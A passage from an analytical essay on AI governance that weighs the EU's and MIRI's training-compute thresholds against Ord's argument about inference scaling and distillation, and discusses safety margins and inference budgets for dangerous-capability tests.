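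A third is more than 30 times the 1 per cent that the survey gives as a typical upper limit for fine-tuning. None of the survey's techniques would reach a third; the most compute-intensive, Minerva's fine-tuning, took about 10 per cent. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 20 per cent, so it would also fall short if a separate company had done it.

For models with systemic risk, the compute count includes private data generation. Suppose a company fine-tunes such a model on text the model wrote, keeping one sample in ten, and the training uses 1 per cent of the model's original training compute. Each token kept takes 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 20 for generating the ten candidates, so the total rises from 1 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. To reach a third of the original training compute, the company would have to discard about 96 samples for each one it kept.

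The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes it as forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. This treats small and large models equally, but it measures the compute a modifier uses rather than the resulting improvement. A modification could therefore change a model's capabilities significantly, meeting the Commission's underlying criterion, while using far less than a third of the original training compute.

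The guidelines aren't legally binding and leave room for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider. The Commission says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider is responsible for smaller modifications, including most of the elicitation techniques in the survey, and should try to foresee their effects.

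### Lower limits in a proposed treaty

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Ruiloba Portilla lists three thresholds:

- Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need declaration, approval and oversight.
- Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.
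- All training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

The post-training limit is absolute, so its effect depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. For a new model at the 10²⁴ limit, it allows post-training with up to 10 per cent of the original compute, which is enough for nearly everything in the survey. For an existing model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it allows only 0.1 per cent. That rules out fine-tuning on the scale of InstructGPT, which took 0.31 per cent, but still permits a verifier at 0.05 per cent. An absolute limit is therefore strictest for the most capable models, whereas the EU's relative test allows more compute for them.

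Neither kind of limit covers a technique that only uses more compute when the model runs.

### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord made this problem the centre of an argument in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He estimated that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and suggested a rule of thumb:

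effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

where the inference term is the increase over the model's normal use. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would be below the EU's threshold but perform like a model far above it.

The table shows how much extra inference a model would need to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using Ord's figure of 0.7 and the two ends of his range.

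| Model's training compute | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100× | 27× | 10× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10,000× | 720× | 100× |
| 10²² FLOP | 1,000,000× | 19,000× | 1,000× |

The bottom row is probably beyond current methods, since Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that techniques would span more than three or four orders of magnitude even when combined. But the top row is within the range that reasoning models already use.

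Someone who needs a large multiplier for only a few tasks can afford it. If an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens, 100,000 times as many would cost about $90 at the 2024 price Erdil quotes for Llama 3 70B. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that high inference costs make stolen or openly published models less useful to anyone who wants to run them on a large scale. But a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good performance on only a few tasks, and inference scaling increases the number of models that can provide it.

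Ord objects that including inference compute in the threshold would make the rule depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. Current rules identify potentially dangerous models, and regulators would find it much harder to identify dangerous uses.

### Turning inference into training data

Ord also argues that a developer could use extra inference during training. The developer runs a model with a large inference budget, collects its best answers and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra computation. The developer then repeats the process with the new model, a method called iterated distillation and amplification.

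DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. In each round, a network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search program to look ahead, and then learned to predict the moves the search chose. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because much of what had once required search was now in the network's parameters.

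If this worked as well for language models as it did for Go, a developer could keep improving a model without increasing the compute per answer. Limits on how far users can scale inference wouldn't prevent that. Ord is unsure it would work, because the process might level off quickly or require ever larger models. In October 2025, he noted that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with it for language models. Many language tasks also lack a reliable check, unlike Go, which has a clear winner.

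The EU threshold covers this route better than it covers inference after release, because compute used to generate private training data counts toward it. Ord worries that the Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could develop a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. The Commission's guidance narrows this gap a little. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. That might cover an unreleased model used to write training data for a company's products, but the guidance doesn't discuss this case.

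### Do plateaus save the thresholds?

Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord in August 2026 with the comparison of public benchmark results described earlier. He concludes from the plateaus in those results that the amount of training compute limits how much inference can add, so thresholds remain useful if regulators allow for the possible gain.

Ruiloba Portilla's data support a modest version of this conclusion. Among public models tested in the usual way, extra tokens don't improve performance without limit, and the best scores need both training and inference compute. The comparison of the two gpt-oss models also suggests that larger models gain more from extra tokens on harder tasks. If dangerous tasks are among the harder ones, a small model would have more trouble catching up on them. This comparison is evidence against his own claim that inference replaces training most effectively on harder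 tasks.

Even if performance plateaus, a threshold is safe only if the plateau for models below it stays below the dangerous level of performance. In his data, newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving up to larger budgets. He had too few results to tell whether this was also true among models with the same training compute, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

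The analysis also covers only single benchmark runs and leaves out repeated sampling with filtered answers, the method with the longest range in the AlphaCode results. The benchmarks mostly test science, mathematics and reasoning over documents, so they provide little evidence about persuasion or long operations against a computer network.

Ord had anticipated the point about plateaus. In February 2025 he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but by October he wrote only of complicating it. He now argues that regulators needn't abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable. The remaining disagreement is about how much room thresholds should leave.

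Ruiloba Portilla considers the argument about training data harder to dismiss. He found that models had become smaller relative to the size that minimizes training compute, by a factor of 0.58 a year, which makes it cheaper to generate data with them. He also estimated how quickly the cost of running a set of benchmarks was falling at fixed scores. The median rate was 73-fold a year, but a weighted average gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying score level. Costs are clearly falling, but the rate is very uncertain. Cheap data generation shows that developers could run Ord's loop, but not that they do or that it works.

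Ord suggests two ways to adapt the rules. A regulator could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning well. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the boundary less clear. Alternatively, the regulator could rely more on tests of what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU can do this through its power to designate models, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't allow it.

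### How large should a safety margin be?

Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do, because people may find better techniques after the test. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available and to treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that developers take protective measures at a lower score than the one considered dangerous.

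Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and considered a threshold reached if the model passed half the tasks. At a 10 per cent success rate, someone who can recognize a success has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one in ten independent attempts. Part of the buffer from setting the pass mark this low therefore covers repeated sampling, a technique people already know, and only the rest is left for future techniques.

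A developer can convert an expected CEG into a safety margin for test scores. Suppose the developer considers a score of 60 per cent on some test dangerous, and scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If it expects new techniques to bring a further CEG of g over the next two years, the margin below 60 per cent is 10 × log₁₀(g) points.

The table applies this to Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold growth a year and Lifland and colleagues' estimate of tenfold (range fourfold to fortyfold). The last column gives the equivalent limit on training compute, assuming that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would score 60 per cent with today's techniques.

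| Growth in CEG per year | CEG after two years | Score at which to act | Equivalent training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 | 50% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4× | 16 | 48% | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | 100 | 40% | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40× | 1,600 | 28% | 6 × 10²² FLOP |

The limit varies across the rows by a factor of almost 180, from slightly above the EU's threshold to well below MIRI's ban. The data are not enough to determine which row is right.

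Moving a CEG from one benchmark to another adds further error. For example, Minerva's fine-tuning added 12.6 points on MATH, but its fitted CEG of 1,700 would require a margin of 32 points on the developer's test. Even the safer lower bound of 67 would require 18 points. A developer that tried the technique on its own test could measure the gain in points and wouldn't need the CEG.

This suggests using CEGs only for a rough idea of how much a model might improve, and setting the safety buffer from gains measured on the dangerous task itself. A developer could compare last year's techniques with this year's on the same model, then repeat the test as new techniques appear. Davidson and colleagues add that the buffer can be smaller if a developer monitors how people use its model and can block risky enhancements. This works when the model runs on the company's own service, but not once people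 have downloaded its parameters, because the developer can't withdraw them.

### Whose inference budget should a test imitate?

Every test result also depends on the inference budget. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account, but someone still has to choose the amount. METR's 2024 tests allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its agents had stopped improving. At Erdil's price for Llama 3 70B, that many tokens would cost about 45 cents. Someone willing to spend $10,000 on one task could buy about 11 billion tokens at the same price, or 22,000 times as many.

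The right test budget depends on the harm. An attacker with $10,000 can spend all of it on breaking into one valuable computer system, but has only one cent per message, or about 11,000 tokens, for sending a million personalized scam messages. An ordinary customer's budget might therefore be realistic for testing the scam but far too small for testing the break-in.

The scoring method should also match the situation. An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked, and can try again without being caught, needs only one success, so pass@k is the right measure. If a failed attempt would expose the attacker, the model's first answer matters more.

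Testers can't always afford to spend as much per task as the person they want to imitate. At $10,000 a task, a set of 200 tasks would cost $2 million. They can instead run all the tasks at several smaller budgets and a few tasks at a very large one, and publish the score at each. If the scores have levelled off, a larger budget with the same method would probably add little. If they are still rising at the largest budget, the developer should treat that score as a minimum and set its margin above what a determined user could afford.
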